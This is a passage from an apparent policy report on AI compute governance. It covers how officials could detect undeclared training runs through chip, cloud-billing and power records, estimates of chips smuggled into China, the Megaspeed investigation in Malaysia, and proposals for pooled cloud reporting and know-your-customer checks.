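- Did anyone use a *declared* cluster for a large job without declaring the job?
- Does anyone have a large cluster that they haven't declared at all?

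The capacity balance can help find hidden jobs on known clusters, and the chip balance can help find hidden clusters. Both depend on the declared work being real, since a developer could otherwise fill the account with jobs that never ran. Neither balance depends on whether a model passed its safety tests, so an official who only wants to find unreported runs could skip that question.

A developer might try to stay under the limit by running half of a large job on a known cluster and the other half on a hidden one. Baker and colleagues suggest leaving a buffer for this, for example by setting the limit for each check at half the overall limit.

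They also discuss utilization, which can range from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the job, the hardware and the programming. They write that there is no simple way to work out a chip's rate of computation from outside measurements. A dishonest developer can exploit this. In the example above, the developer could declare the other 2.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP of work, omit the hidden run of 10²⁶ FLOP and claim that its utilization was only 28%. The figures would add up, and 28% is well within the normal range.

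Baker and colleagues describe three ways to make this harder:

- The official can count chip-hours and assume that the developer works efficiently. At 40% utilization, the declared work needs only about 170 million of the cluster's 240 million chip-hours. The developer then has to explain the other 70 million.
- The official can use measurements such as power use to estimate how many operations the chips performed, and compare this with the number the declared work needed. Chips often repeat calculations during training because this can be quicker than fetching stored results, so the official would have to limit how much repetition a developer can claim.
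- The official can check that the pattern of power use or data traffic over time matches what the declared jobs should produce.

All three can lead to false accusations or missed runs. If the official assumes 50% utilization and an honest developer manages only 40%, a fifth of the developer's chip-hours will be unexplained. Baker and colleagues suggest helping such a developer become more efficient, perhaps with compensation. A dishonest developer might also be able to compress a declared job into fewer chip-hours while keeping its power pattern the same, though Baker and colleagues don't know how practical this would be.

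### Workload registries and partial re-running

Scher and Thiergart propose that data centers keep a registry of how their chips have been used. Inspectors would verify as many entries as they could. The data center would then have to show that the remaining unverified chip-hours were too few for a forbidden training run.

On the cluster in the example, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP at 40% utilization takes about 69 million chip-hours, or 29% of the total. Inspectors who had verified 75% of the chip-hours could therefore rule out such a run. But if the developer reached 60% utilization, the run would take only 19% of the total, and inspectors would have to verify more than 81%. To rule out a run of 10²⁵ FLOP at 60% utilization, they would have to verify more than 98%.

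Inspectors could check an entry by repeating small parts of the training run. They can't repeat the whole run, because that would cost about as much as the original. During training, developers save snapshots of the model called checkpoints. An inspector would pick two neighboring checkpoints at random, repeat the training from the earlier one with the same code and data, and see whether the result is close to the later one.

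A match shows that the declared code and data can produce that result. It does not show that the developer actually did the training. Baker and colleagues describe several ways to cheat:

- A developer could join together records from different runs and present them as one. Suppose the records have 1,000 segments and there is one false join. An inspector who repeats 30 segments at random has only a 3% chance of testing the join, so inspectors would also need a cheap test that they can apply to every segment.
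- A developer could write "training" code that merely copies in finished parameters hidden in the data.
- A developer could do a job once and claim to have done it twice. Repeating part of the job will confirm the result without revealing how many times it ran, so inspectors would have to look for entries that are nearly the same.
- A developer could declare code with a lot of useless extra calculations and never run them. Baker and colleagues think this would be harder to counter than duplicate claims.

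Some of these tricks become much harder if developers have to use a verifiably random starting point and training data order. Researchers have tested such defenses in only a few experiments. A random order also doesn't work when the model keeps generating new training data as it learns.

Honest developers could fail the test too. Many chips add numbers in a slightly different order each time, so rounding errors change the result. In some experiments these differences were small compared with the signs of cheating, so inspectors may be able to allow for them.

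### Which parts exist

Some of these checks are possible now. Cloud providers' billing records already contain chip-hours, and both formulas for the size of a run are in common use. Scher and Thiergart argue that inspectors could start visiting data centers and counting chips immediately if governments gave them access. Baker and colleagues argue that whistleblower programs, which need no new technology, could also start now, but they are unsure how well such programs would work against a small and loyal group.

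Independent checks of what the chips did are mostly proposals. To repeat parts of a training run, inspectors need the developer's code, data and model, which are among its most valuable secrets. Baker and colleagues propose doing this on a "trusted cluster" that both sides can inspect and guard. It would take in the secrets and release only a short answer about compliance. Scher and Thiergart call this kind of shared infrastructure a tall order and say the vast majority of the methods they cover need years of research first.

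The measuring equipment is another obstacle. Baker and colleagues estimate that keeping errors small may require one sensor for every AI chip, which would mean making and installing millions of them. Governments could use one per rack and accept larger errors, but large errors make it possible to hide a run.

Chips could one day do some of the accounting themselves. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each chip in a tamper-proof case with a second processor that monitors it. These processors could certify that a model took less than a certain number of FLOP to train, without revealing the exact number. This would largely remove the need to guess at utilization. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible, but expect early versions to compromise on security. O'Gara and colleagues, who held a workshop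 on such mechanisms in 2024, also treat secure reports from chips as a subject for research.

Scher and Thiergart suggest a simpler approach that avoids some of the accounting. Governments could require groups of, say, 128 chips to have fast connections with each other but very slow connections to everything else. The chips could still answer users' questions in text, but they couldn't efficiently take part in a large training run. An official could then largely ignore them when looking for hidden runs. Scher and Thiergart think this needs only minor changes to existing technology, although inspectors would need physical access to check that nobody had added a faster cable.

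Comparing a developer's declaration with its cloud provider's records is probably the most practical check for now. Erben and colleagues think this is technically feasible because providers already collect much of the data. The law is a bigger problem for the EU, since about 75% of data centers are outside Europe. Erben and colleagues suggest a voluntary version, in which regulators encourage developers to request the data from their cloud providers and submit it as proof. Honest developers might well agree, but one with an unreported run would have a strong reason to refuse.

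## What has happened when the records were compared?

No one is publicly known to have exposed an undeclared training run by comparing the records of chip sellers, cloud providers and developers. So far people have mostly compared records about chips. Researchers have estimated how many AI chips exist, who owns them and how many reached China illegally, and journalists have reported on a company that seemed to have 50,000 fewer chips than it had imported. They worked largely from public documents and press reports, so a regulator with confidential filings could probably do better.

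### From revenue to chips

Nvidia publishes its revenue from AI hardware every quarter but seldom says how many chips it sold. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its chip-sales data explains how the research group estimates that number. Its researchers split the revenue among chip models, mostly using what Nvidia tells investors about each product. They then divide each model's share by an average price based on press reports, analysts' estimates and occasional remarks by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang.

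The estimated number of chips depends heavily on the assumed price. The researchers attribute about $126 billion of revenue through October 2025 to Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200. That comes to 4.2 million chips at $30,000 each, or about 5 million at $25,000.

The researchers compare their model's estimates with Huang's statement in late 2025 that Nvidia had shipped 4 million Hoppers and 3 million newer Blackwell chips by October, excluding sales to China. The model gives 4.3 million Hoppers and 2.54 million Blackwells. These figures are fairly close for an estimate from public accounts, and Huang was probably using round numbers. But the Hopper comparison is only partly independent, because the researchers raised their Hopper prices for 2024 and 2025 partly in response to his statement. The Blackwell estimate is 460,000 chips short, or more than a million H100-equivalents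 if each Blackwell counts as 2.5 H100s. The researchers suspect that they assigned some revenue to the wrong generation or set the Blackwell price too high, but they did not try to settle the question.

### From chips to owners

Estimating who owns the chips takes more guesswork. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for chip ownership starts from Nvidia's statements that a handful of very large customers account for about half of its data-center revenue. Analysts at Bloomberg and the research firm Omdia have estimated how much each of these customers buys. Epoch AI adjusted these estimates until they fitted both Nvidia's statements and each company's investment spending. For example, it raised Meta's share from 11% to about 13%, because at 11%, Nvidia hardware would have made up a shrinking part of Meta's investment in 2025 even though Meta was spending heavily on AI.

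Adjusting Meta's share to fit its spending is a kind of reconciliation, but the researchers can't then use the spending as an independent check on the share.

According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) own over 70% of the world's AI computing power. Google has about 5 million H100-equivalents, of which almost 4 million are in chips of its own design (90% interval 3.1 to 4.5 million). The interval for CoreWeave, a large AI cloud company, is much narrower (811,000 to 866,000) because CoreWeave publishes the power capacity of its data centers. Epoch AI's *FAQ* explains that the intervals come from a computer model that tries many combinations of the uncertain inputs. Some figures have no interval because the researchers have not modeled their uncertainty.

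There is no detailed breakdown by owner for about a quarter of the computing power Nvidia has sold. That quarter is at least 2.5 million H100-equivalents, since Nvidia chips make up most of the roughly 20 million that all chip companies had sold by the end of 2025. Dozens of smaller cloud companies may own most of it. This gap is a particular problem because most smuggled chips also seem to pass through server makers and smaller cloud companies in Asia.

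A chip's owner may also differ from its user. The ownership data list a rented chip under the cloud company, even if OpenAI or Anthropic uses it all year.

The delay between sale and use adds more uncertainty. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that about 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents were working at the end of 2025 if installation takes three months, but only about 12 million if it takes six. Researchers have tied less than half of the total to particular buildings. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* covered 86 sites in September 2026 that held an estimated 44% of global AI computing power.

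### Chips smuggled into China

The difference between a three-month and a six-month delay is 4 million H100-equivalents, several times the number that smugglers have probably taken into China. An official therefore couldn't work out how many chips were smuggled by subtracting the chips in working data centers from the chips sold. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) instead makes two estimates, one from evidence outside China and one from the market inside it.

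The *diversion* estimate starts with chips that left the legal supply chain. The researchers collected twelve cases from 2024 and 2025, mainly from indictments and investigative journalism, which together involve about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases make up nearly 90% of that total. In the largest, US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia hardware. Prosecutors explicitly allege only that $510 million worth of servers reached China, although other passages in the indictment suggest they believe at least half of the $2.5 billion worth did. The other large case is Megaspeed, the cloud company with the apparent shortfall of 50,000 chips.

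The researchers reduce the total because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China. They then increase it to account for undetected smuggling, and this adjustment matters more. Their central assumption, influenced by evidence on tax evasion and corporate fraud, is that about 25% of diverted chips are detected. They allow for a range of 10% to 80%, although a note to the same study puts the upper end at 60%. The estimate is eight times as large at 10% as at 80%, and they say they can't confidently choose between the two from the evidence.

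The *resale* estimate starts inside China, where selling the chips is legal and journalists have interviewed dealers. The researchers multiply the number of dealers by the number of chips each sells. For 2024 they assume 38 to 150 dealers, each selling 204 to 12,000 chips a year. They then scale up the result, because some buyers probably arrange their own imports.

| Estimate, to the end of 2025 | Median (H100-equivalents) | 90% interval |
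|---|---|---|
| Diversion | 530,000 | 180,000 to 1.6 million |
| Resale | 700,000 | 230,000 to 2.3 million |
| Combined | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

The combined median is roughly a third of China's total AI computing power. Its interval is narrower than that of either estimate alone, because averaging the two cancels out some of their errors. But the errors are not fully independent, because five of the twelve diversion cases also appear among the resale cases.

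The main earlier estimate came from Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. They estimated that smugglers took about 140,000 chips into China in 2024, with a 90% interval of 20,000 to 800,000. Epoch AI estimates 169,000 for the same year, with an interval of 66,000 to 440,000. The gap is wider in H100-equivalents, with 103,000 from CNAS and 159,000 from Epoch AI, because Epoch AI assumes that fewer of the chips were old A100s. The agreement on chip numbers is weaker evidence than it appears, because Epoch AI's resale estimate takes its 2024 dealer count and most of its assumptions about sales per dealer from CNAS, so the two studies would share any mistake in those.

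None of these figures includes chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. US rules generally allowed such rentals when the researchers made their estimate, and the remote-access rule has since restricted the larger ones. An official could therefore learn nothing about a Chinese developer's training run in a Malaysian data center from even a perfect count of smuggled chips.

Records have been more useful for reconstructing smuggling than for stopping it. The researchers point out that investigators who catch a repeat offender can often trace earlier shipments too. This is one reason the researchers assume a higher detection rate for chip smuggling than for some other kinds of illegal trade.

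### Megaspeed and Speedmatrix

The Megaspeed case is the closest real example of the chip balance described earlier. Megaspeed is a Singapore-based cloud company that buys Nvidia chips and puts them in Malaysian data centers. According to press reporting that Epoch AI quotes, it imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs between its founding in 2023 and November 2025. Nvidia cataloged about 86,000 across Megaspeed's sites. The difference is about 50,000 GPUs, or 37% of the imports.

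The comparison shows a discrepancy but not its cause. The chips could have been in storage, in transit or at a site that Nvidia didn't count, or someone could have sent them to China. Epoch AI's researchers allow that none may have been diverted.

On 18 November 2026, the Singapore broadcaster CNA reported that Megaspeed faced a US investigation into whether it had served as a way to get around export controls, and that Malaysia was investigating its local unit, Speedmatrix. Megaspeed denies the allegations and says it takes its duties under US law extremely seriously, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*. Later that month, Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said that checks on Speedmatrix were still under way and referred questions about a police investigation to the home minister, according to The Straits Times' *Not all data centres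 need to declare GPUs under new US rule*. By 1 December, the US government had blacklisted several entities affiliated with Megaspeed, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs*. None of this coverage reports a finding from either country's investigation.

Johari's statements also show how hard it is to turn a suspicion into a case. On 12 November he acknowledged that some companies had rented space in Malaysian data centers, imported GPUs legally and then shipped them abroad, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia plans new law using data center power consumption*. Six days later, CNA reported that he said Malaysia had not yet received evidence that any tenant had re-exported chips in breach of US rules. He wanted names and shipping manifests before he would act.

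### Malaysia's disclosure plan

The law that Johari announced on 12 November would require data centers to disclose how many GPUs they import, how much power they use, where they are, and who their operators and very large customers are. In principle, this would give Malaysia a chip count and a way to check it. By the time of the announcement, the government had approved 117 data center projects, 55 of which were operating.

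Johari later limited the plan to GPUs under US export controls. This makes sense for catching smugglers, but it would make compute accounting harder. If a data center also had chips not covered by those controls, they would add to its power use without appearing in its chip disclosure. The digital ministry expects to put its data center bill before parliament in 2027, so there are no disclosures under the bill to compare yet.

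In the meantime, Johari's trade ministry is gathering what information it can. A securities analyst quoted by The Straits Times finds the ministry's lack of customer data understandable, because operators have never had to disclose it and most have signed confidentiality agreements with their clients.

On 1 December Johari told parliament, "We do not even know who is importing these chips." He asked the United States for a list of companies that import Nvidia's AI chips, so that customs officials could check whether anyone ships them elsewhere. The first monthly US reports on exports to Malaysia and four other countries were also due on 1 December, and they should contain some of the names he wants. The United States has begun to collect sales records, and Malaysia can inspect the buildings where the chips should be. Sharing the records may not be simple, because US law generally keeps export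 license information confidential and The Straits Times reports that Malaysia wants the information for a public registry.

Malaysia has controlled the export and transit of powerful AI chips from the United States since 2025. The Straits Times, citing the digital minister, dates additional requirements to July 2026. Since controls were already in place, that date may be a mistake or may refer to a further change. Either way, officials learn little about who brought chips into the country from a duty that applies when the chips leave.

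### What an electricity meter can show

A data center's power use can give an upper limit on the number of busy chips, but not an exact count. Calculating that limit requires knowing how much power each chip uses, including its share of the power used by the server and network. Epoch AI worked this out from CoreWeave's accounts. During 2024, CoreWeave added 197,000 GPUs, almost all H100s or H200s, and 290 megawatts of capacity. That comes to 1,472 watts per GPU, about twice the chip's own rating of 700 watts. The estimate for the newer B200 is 2,080 watts.

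Suppose a Malaysian data center has 100 megawatts for its computers, not counting cooling:

- 100 million watts ÷ 1,472 watts ≈ 68,000 H100s
- 100 million watts ÷ 2,080 watts ≈ 48,000 B200s

An operator that claims to have 80,000 H100s working at full load is therefore wrong or lying. But an official who doesn't know the type of chip can't tell whether the limit is 68,000 H100s or 48,000 B200s. The uncertainty about computing power is even larger, because that many B200s are about as fast as 120,000 H100s.

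The true number can also be well below the limit. If the computers draw only 50 megawatts, the building might contain 34,000 busy H100s, a larger number of partly idle ones, or a few thousand alongside ordinary servers. If the 100 megawatts is for the whole building and a fifth goes to cooling and other equipment, the limits themselves fall to about 54,000 H100s or 38,000 B200s.

Tom's Hardware makes a similar argument and concludes that reliable checks would need physical audits or a way to track individual processors. Johari did not say whether operators would have to disclose chip models and serial numbers, or whether inspectors would visit. The article also assumes that operators would report the rated power of their equipment, not the power it draws. If so, the power figure would add little, because it would only reflect what the operator says it installed.

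Metered power would be much better at exposing a large discrepancy. Epoch AI's researchers assume that 80% of Megaspeed's 50,000 missing GPUs are B200s. If the rest are H100s, running all of them would take about 98 megawatts. A claim that they were all running in Malaysia would be very hard to believe if no electricity bill there showed that much power. But a lack of power use wouldn't disprove a claim that the chips were still in their boxes.

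(Malaysia also plans to charge data centers for all the electricity capacity they reserve, even if they don't use it. This would make it more expensive to keep a half-empty building as cover for re-exports.)

The method works well for a cooperative company. For 2025, CoreWeave published its power capacity but not its GPU count. Epoch AI converted the 490 megawatts that CoreWeave added that year into about 247,000 GPUs, with a 90% interval of 237,000 to 258,000. At typical rental prices, the fleet should have earned about $4.9 billion in 2025, and CoreWeave reported $5.1 billion. But Epoch AI had to assume that CoreWeave bought the same mix of chips as Nvidia's other customers outside China. It also took CoreWeave's power figures at face value, which would be unwise with a company suspected of smuggling.

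### From chips to training runs

Developers' public records contain less information. For *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed*, Ríos, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of training hardware in the 4,000 most-downloaded models, as of early May 2026, on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models. Their software searched each model's description and any linked research paper or code for terms such as "CUDA", the name of Nvidia's programming platform. It found no sign of the hardware used for more than 40% of the models. Disclosure is no better for closed models, whose developers don't release the parameters. Ríos and colleagues note that Epoch AI's database of notable models lists training hardware for only 38% of the closed models it covers. They expect the share of developers that report it directly to be even lower.

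The study is better evidence about the habits of open-model developers than about frontier training. Downloads measure popularity, and many popular models are probably too small to meet any reporting threshold. A mention of CUDA is also weak evidence, since a developer can release code that runs on Nvidia chips without having trained the model on them. A regulator may also be able to demand details that developers don't publish, as the EU's AI Office can.

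Even so, gaps in the records prevent outsiders from making the most useful comparison. An open model's published size and training data give one estimate of its computation, but checking that estimate against the hardware requires knowing the chip type, the number of chips and how many hours they ran. Knowing only the brand isn't enough, because an Nvidia H100 is about three times as fast as an A100, and a B200 is about 2.5 times as fast as an H100. Two Nvidia clusters with the same number of chips could therefore differ eightfold in speed.

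An outsider who wanted to match an OpenAI or Anthropic model to a cloud provider's records would not know which provider to ask. Public sources link both companies to chips from Nvidia, Google and Amazon, but according to Ríos and colleagues, neither discloses which hardware it used to train which model.

Estimates of each developer's total computing power don't solve this. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) relies on power capacity and spending because developers rarely disclose their exact chips. OpenAI is the easiest to estimate because it has published its total power capacity. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 1.25 to 2.19 million. For Google DeepMind, which shares its parent company's chips with cloud customers and other Google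 products, the interval is 1.0 to 2.5 million.

The interval for OpenAI is wide enough to contain almost 25 clusters of 38,000 H100s, each able to complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about three months. The figure is therefore too uncertain to show whether OpenAI carried out a particular run.

Better totals would still not show what the chips were doing. MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers, had to publish their spending on computing for research and development when they joined the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* found that less than half of this money went on final training runs, which produce the released models. Epoch AI had earlier found the same pattern at OpenAI in 2024. Much of the rest goes on experiments, so a cloud provider's records will normally show far more computing than a developer's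 released models needed, even if the developer has declared everything it should.

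## Can pooled cloud reports reveal a run that no single provider sees whole?

A developer can rent chips from several cloud companies at once, often for ordinary reasons such as price or a shortage of available chips. If each provider must report only the customers who use more than 10²⁶ FLOP on its own machines, a customer can use more than that in total without appearing in any report.

Suppose one company rents H100s from three providers in the same year. At 40% utilization, an H100 performs about 1.44 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per hour, so each provider can turn its billing records into a rough total:

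| Provider | Chip-hours billed | Estimated FLOP | Over 10²⁶? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 28 million | 4.0 × 10²⁵ | No |
| B | 24 million | 3.5 × 10²⁵ | No |
| C | 31 million | 4.5 × 10²⁵ | No |
| All three | 83 million | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | Yes |

Comparing different layers doesn't reveal the run's total size. The chip sellers' records match the chips installed at each of the three providers, and each provider can account for all its chip-hours with bills to real customers. The total appears only when someone combines the providers' figures, and none of the main duties in force in December 2026 requires the providers to pool them.

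Even the pooled total is only an upper limit, since the customer may have trained three smaller models instead of one large one.

If the customer split one run to stay below the reporting threshold, that is compute structuring, a term borrowed from banking, where people split a large payment into small ones to avoid a report. GovAI's *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service*, published in December 2023, recommended monitoring computing use below the threshold, partly to detect structuring. Seferis and Fist have since worked out how providers might do this.

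### Five assumptions

Their method depends on five assumptions:

- Fewer than ten cloud providers can host a frontier training run.
- Providers can record the hardware, duration, network traffic and similar details of each job without seeing the customer's code or data.
- Providers can establish who their customers are.
- Providers can report large jobs and their owners to each other or to a central body, using an identifier in place of the customer's legal name.
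- A developer wants to finish training a frontier model within about 18 months. (The typical time is nearer 100 days.)

The assumption about the developer's schedule makes the task easier because oversight only has to slow secret training, not make it impossible. Seferis and Fist would be satisfied if a secret run had to take three years or more, because other models would have overtaken the resulting model by then.

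Providers already keep most of the records that the method needs, but they share only some of them with each other or a central body. Seferis and Fist see the remaining obstacle as political, since the United States, the EU and China would have to agree on a procedure. They suggest that providers might start exchanging information voluntarily before any such agreement.

### Sorting the jobs

The method first sorts each job into one of three classes: "training", "potentially training" or "non-training". If the customer says that a job is training, the provider accepts this. Otherwise, it compares three measurements with fixed thresholds:

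- the total number of operations
- the average speed, in operations per second
- the bandwidth between machines, meaning how quickly they can exchange data

A job counts as training if it reaches all three thresholds, potentially training if it reaches one or two, and non-training if it reaches none. The provider ignores any description other than "training", so a customer can't get a job into a safer class by describing it as something else.

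These measurements fit large training runs well, since thousands of chips have to work quickly and keep sharing their results. Some other work, such as a large climate simulation, could also reach all three thresholds, and the rule would mislabel it as training. Seferis and Fist accept such mistakes because they would rather inspect a harmless job than miss a dangerous one.

Seferis and Fist also argue that disguising a training job has limited use. A customer can add unrelated activity, but this can't reduce the operations, speed or bandwidth that the training needs. The argument is sound as long as the thresholds are below what a frontier run requires. That requirement keeps falling, because better methods reduce the computation needed for a given level of ability by a factor of about three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would take about 10²⁵ in two years. Seferis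 and Fist therefore want experts to review the thresholds regularly.

For a legal limit of 10²⁶ FLOP, they suggest sorting individual jobs with a threshold of 10²⁴, so that the parts of a divided run still count. All three providers in the example would easily exceed it. But about 290 H100s can perform 10²⁴ FLOP in 100 days at 40% utilization, and far more than ten companies can rent out that many chips. The assumption of fewer than ten providers covers only companies that could host a whole frontier run, so a pool meant to catch divided runs would also need the companies that could host a part.

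The market for rented computing is broader than that assumption suggests. Copenhagen Economics (2025), a consultancy, found many providers of computing for generative AI, including several new and fast-growing ones, and customers who use more than one. Its research covers everyday model use as well as training, so it doesn't show how many providers could host the largest runs. But it suggests that using several providers is normal and should not count as suspicious by itself.

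### How well can a provider recognize training?

Some experiments suggest that software can recognize training from a provider's measurements. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a review of 20 proposed mechanisms, cites classifiers that identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model, using data from the MIT Supercloud, a research computing system. Seferis and Fist warn that the public datasets don't represent frontier training, and Ansari notes that no one has systematically tested classifiers on customers who are trying to avoid detection. Accuracy also falls when a customer divides the work among providers, which is the case that pooling is meant to address.

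Frequent power measurements may be more useful for this than an ordinary electricity bill. Training repeats the same cycle of calculations many times, and in many runs all the chips go through the cycle together, so the building's power use has a rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a method that follows this rhythm as it speeds up and slows down. The method detected at least 96% of training runs that the operator had declared as inference but not otherwise tried to hide, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. It needs a meter that takes at least two readings per second.

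This result helps fill a gap Ansari had identified six months earlier, when no published study gave a false-alarm rate for detecting training from power use. But Kimpson and colleagues used simulated data centers, so error rates in a real building could differ. A power meter also can't show which customer is training a model if several share the building, so a regulator would still need the cloud provider's records to identify the customer.

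### Adding up one customer's jobs

Once providers have sorted the jobs, the method gathers each customer's potential training jobs from all providers and looks at every possible period between the start of the earliest job and the end of the latest. It adds together jobs that ran one after another, and jobs that ran at the same time if the data traffic between them suggests they were connected. It then checks combinations of both.

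The method marks the customer "to be inspected" if a combined total reaches the legal limit, or if the combined work is fast enough to finish a frontier run in less than three or four years.

If the three jobs in the example ran one after another, their total of 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP would lead to an inspection. The method doesn't distinguish related jobs from unrelated ones, so three unrelated models would produce the same result as one large one.

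Using the speed test, any one of the three providers could mark this customer for inspection from its own records, without pooling. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP over three years needs an average speed of about 1.06 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. Provider B, which did the least work, averaged about 1.1 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s even if its job took the whole year.

However, the speed test would also flag many other customers. About 2,600 H100s running at 40% utilization would reach the test's threshold. A company that rented them for a single day would perform less than a thousandth of 10²⁶ FLOP, but would still trigger an inspection. Seferis and Fist assume that false alarms are a minor problem because few companies can afford frontier training, but far more can afford to rent 2,600 chips for a day.

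A regulator could raise the speed threshold to avoid this, and pooling would then matter more. But total compute is also a poor test unless the regulator limits the period over which it is counted. A customer that runs 5,000 H100s continuously at 40% utilization will reach 10²⁶ FLOP in about 19 months, however small its individual jobs are. The 18 months in the fifth assumption would be one natural limit, although it would exclude only the customers that accumulate compute most slowly.

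The algorithm would also need a small change. As published, its input is a list of jobs that are running or that the customer has submitted for later. To find a run that took place in stages, providers would have to keep records of finished jobs and include them too.

Seferis and Fist argue that their method would detect nearly all the kinds of structuring they can think of, but they report no trial on real cloud data. Their paper makes a reasonable case that providers could build such a system, but without a trial it can't show how many runs the system would miss or how many honest customers it would flag. The method may also fail for some forms of distributed training. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, finds that cluster thresholds alone would miss some large runs and recommends chip tracking, whistleblower programs and forensic accounting.

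### RAND's doubts about thresholds

In a report of 16 June 2025 on how cloud providers could identify large training runs, RAND researchers doubted that monitoring based on FLOP thresholds would be enough. They used game theory, which models how each side would act if it expected the other to respond in its own interest. This suits the problem because a developer that wants to avoid reporting will plan its work with the threshold in mind. As with any such model, the conclusions depend on the gains and losses the researchers assume for each side.

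According to Ansari, the RAND researchers recommend combining measurements of computing with methods that don't depend on them, such as customer checks. A total of 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP is below a limit of 10²⁶ whoever the customer is, but an official would interpret it differently for a weather service than for a new company with hidden owners.

The RAND researchers also propose a way to recognize AI work of any size. AI models spend much of their time on multiply-accumulate operations, in which a chip multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total. A provider could measure what share of a chip's instructions are multiply-accumulates. A high share suggests AI work, even in a job well below the reporting threshold.

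This would help keep the three-way classification from mistaking a large simulation for training. It probably wouldn't separate training from inference, since both use mostly the same kind of arithmetic. It also requires measurements from inside the chip, whereas cloud bills already list chip-hours.

RAND's position is closer to Seferis and Fist's than it first appears, because both plans need customer checks. Seferis and Fist use these checks mainly to work out which jobs to add together. RAND holds that they can also reveal something about a customer's intentions, which is useful even if the customer has only one job.

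### Knowing who the customer is

Pooling works only if the providers recognize that they have the same customer. If provider C signed its contract with a subsidiary and recorded the subsidiary's name, the pooled records would show two customers, one with 7.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP and one with 4.5 × 10²⁵. Neither total would reach 10²⁶, even though all three providers measured the computing correctly.

Replacing customer names with identifiers doesn't help if each provider invents its own, because no one can match them. A central body would have to assign the identifiers, or providers would have to derive them from something they all collect, such as a company registration number. Providers would also need to record who owns each customer, so that usage by a parent company and its subsidiaries counts toward one total.

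Establishing who owns a cloud customer takes more than a billing address and a payment card. Ansari describes checks that would cover a customer's beneficial owners (the people who ultimately own or control it), key staff and stated purpose. Carnegie Endowment (2026) discusses a proposal to require cloud providers to verify both the buyer and the end user, which matters when a reseller rents chips and passes them on. The remote-access rule already leads some data centers to trace their customers' ultimate parent companies, but it doesn't require them to add up what an American customer uses elsewhere.

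Egan and Heim's *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) proposed a more general system for the United States. Cloud providers would check their customers, look for signs of fraud, keep records and report any customer that matched a high-risk profile set by the government. The Department of Commerce would run the scheme and work with providers on its design. Providers would also keep a running count of each customer's chip-hours, with warnings at set fractions of the legal threshold.

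Those warnings would help with pooling. If providers had to report every customer that reached a quarter of the 10²⁶ limit, all three providers in the example would file, and an official who could match the names could add up the total. If the warnings were set at half the limit, none of the three would file. The fraction has to be low enough to catch the parts of a run but high enough to leave out ordinary customers, and the right level depends partly on how many providers a developer is likely to use.

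### What rivals would learn about each other

Pooling would share some of what a cloud provider knows about its customer with other people, a few of whom might be the customer's competitors. If Google learned that a rival developer had tripled its computing at another provider, it might guess that a new model was coming. It could also use the information to win the developer's cloud business.

Replacing company names with identifiers would offer little protection. Few companies can afford a run of 10²⁵ FLOP, so a rival could often guess the company from the run's total compute and dates.

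Competition law commonly limits the sensitive commercial information that rivals can exchange, because companies that know each other's customers and volumes can more easily avoid competing. Cloud providers would have particular reason for caution, since *How to Regulate the Cloud* (2025) lists studies of their market by authorities in France, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. The voluntary exchange that Seferis and Fist suggest may be the quickest way to start pooling reports, but it is also the most likely to worry these authorities.

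Their other option, reporting to a central body, avoids much of the problem because Provider A would never learn that B and C had the same customer. Each provider would send in its totals, and the central body could add them up and contact the customer directly if the result was over the limit. But the central body would then have the kind of database that Sastry and colleagues warned would attract spies.

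In the United States, the Fourth Amendment also protects cloud customers, both individuals and companies, from unreasonable government searches. It doesn't normally apply to a private company's own record-keeping, but a provider that monitors customers on the government's behalf may count as the government's agent. *Compute Monitoring*, an article in a Harvard law journal, examines this question and distinguishes usage figures from encrypted content, which has stronger protection.

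That distinction makes pooling easier to justify, because it needs only chip-hours, speeds, data traffic and customer identities. The inspection that follows is harder to justify on the same grounds, because an inspector may have to look at the customer's code, training records or finished models to find out whether 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP went into one model or several. The customer could agree to this, but if it refused, officials would need legal authority to see material that cloud providers can't normally see.

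## What falls between the layers, and do they measure the same thing?

Pooling cloud reports works only if a developer rents its chips from a provider that knows who the developer is. Much of the world's AI computing isn't rented this way. Some of it still appears in another layer's records, but some appears nowhere outside the company that uses it. Even when two layers record the same computing, they may use units that an official can't convert without more information.

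### Developers with their own data centers

A developer that owns its data center is not a cloud customer, so no provider bills it for chip-hours. Ansari counts this among the main limits of cloud records. An official looking for such a developer's training run has to rely on the chip seller's records, the electricity meter and the developer's own declarations.

BIS doesn't routinely receive any of these for a site inside the United States. Sheppard's *BIS Buys A New Toaster* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the remote-access rule, notes that the export regulations define even an in-country transfer as a change within a *foreign* country. BIS therefore knows more about an American developer's chips in Malaysia, which appear in the monthly export reports, than about its chips in Texas.

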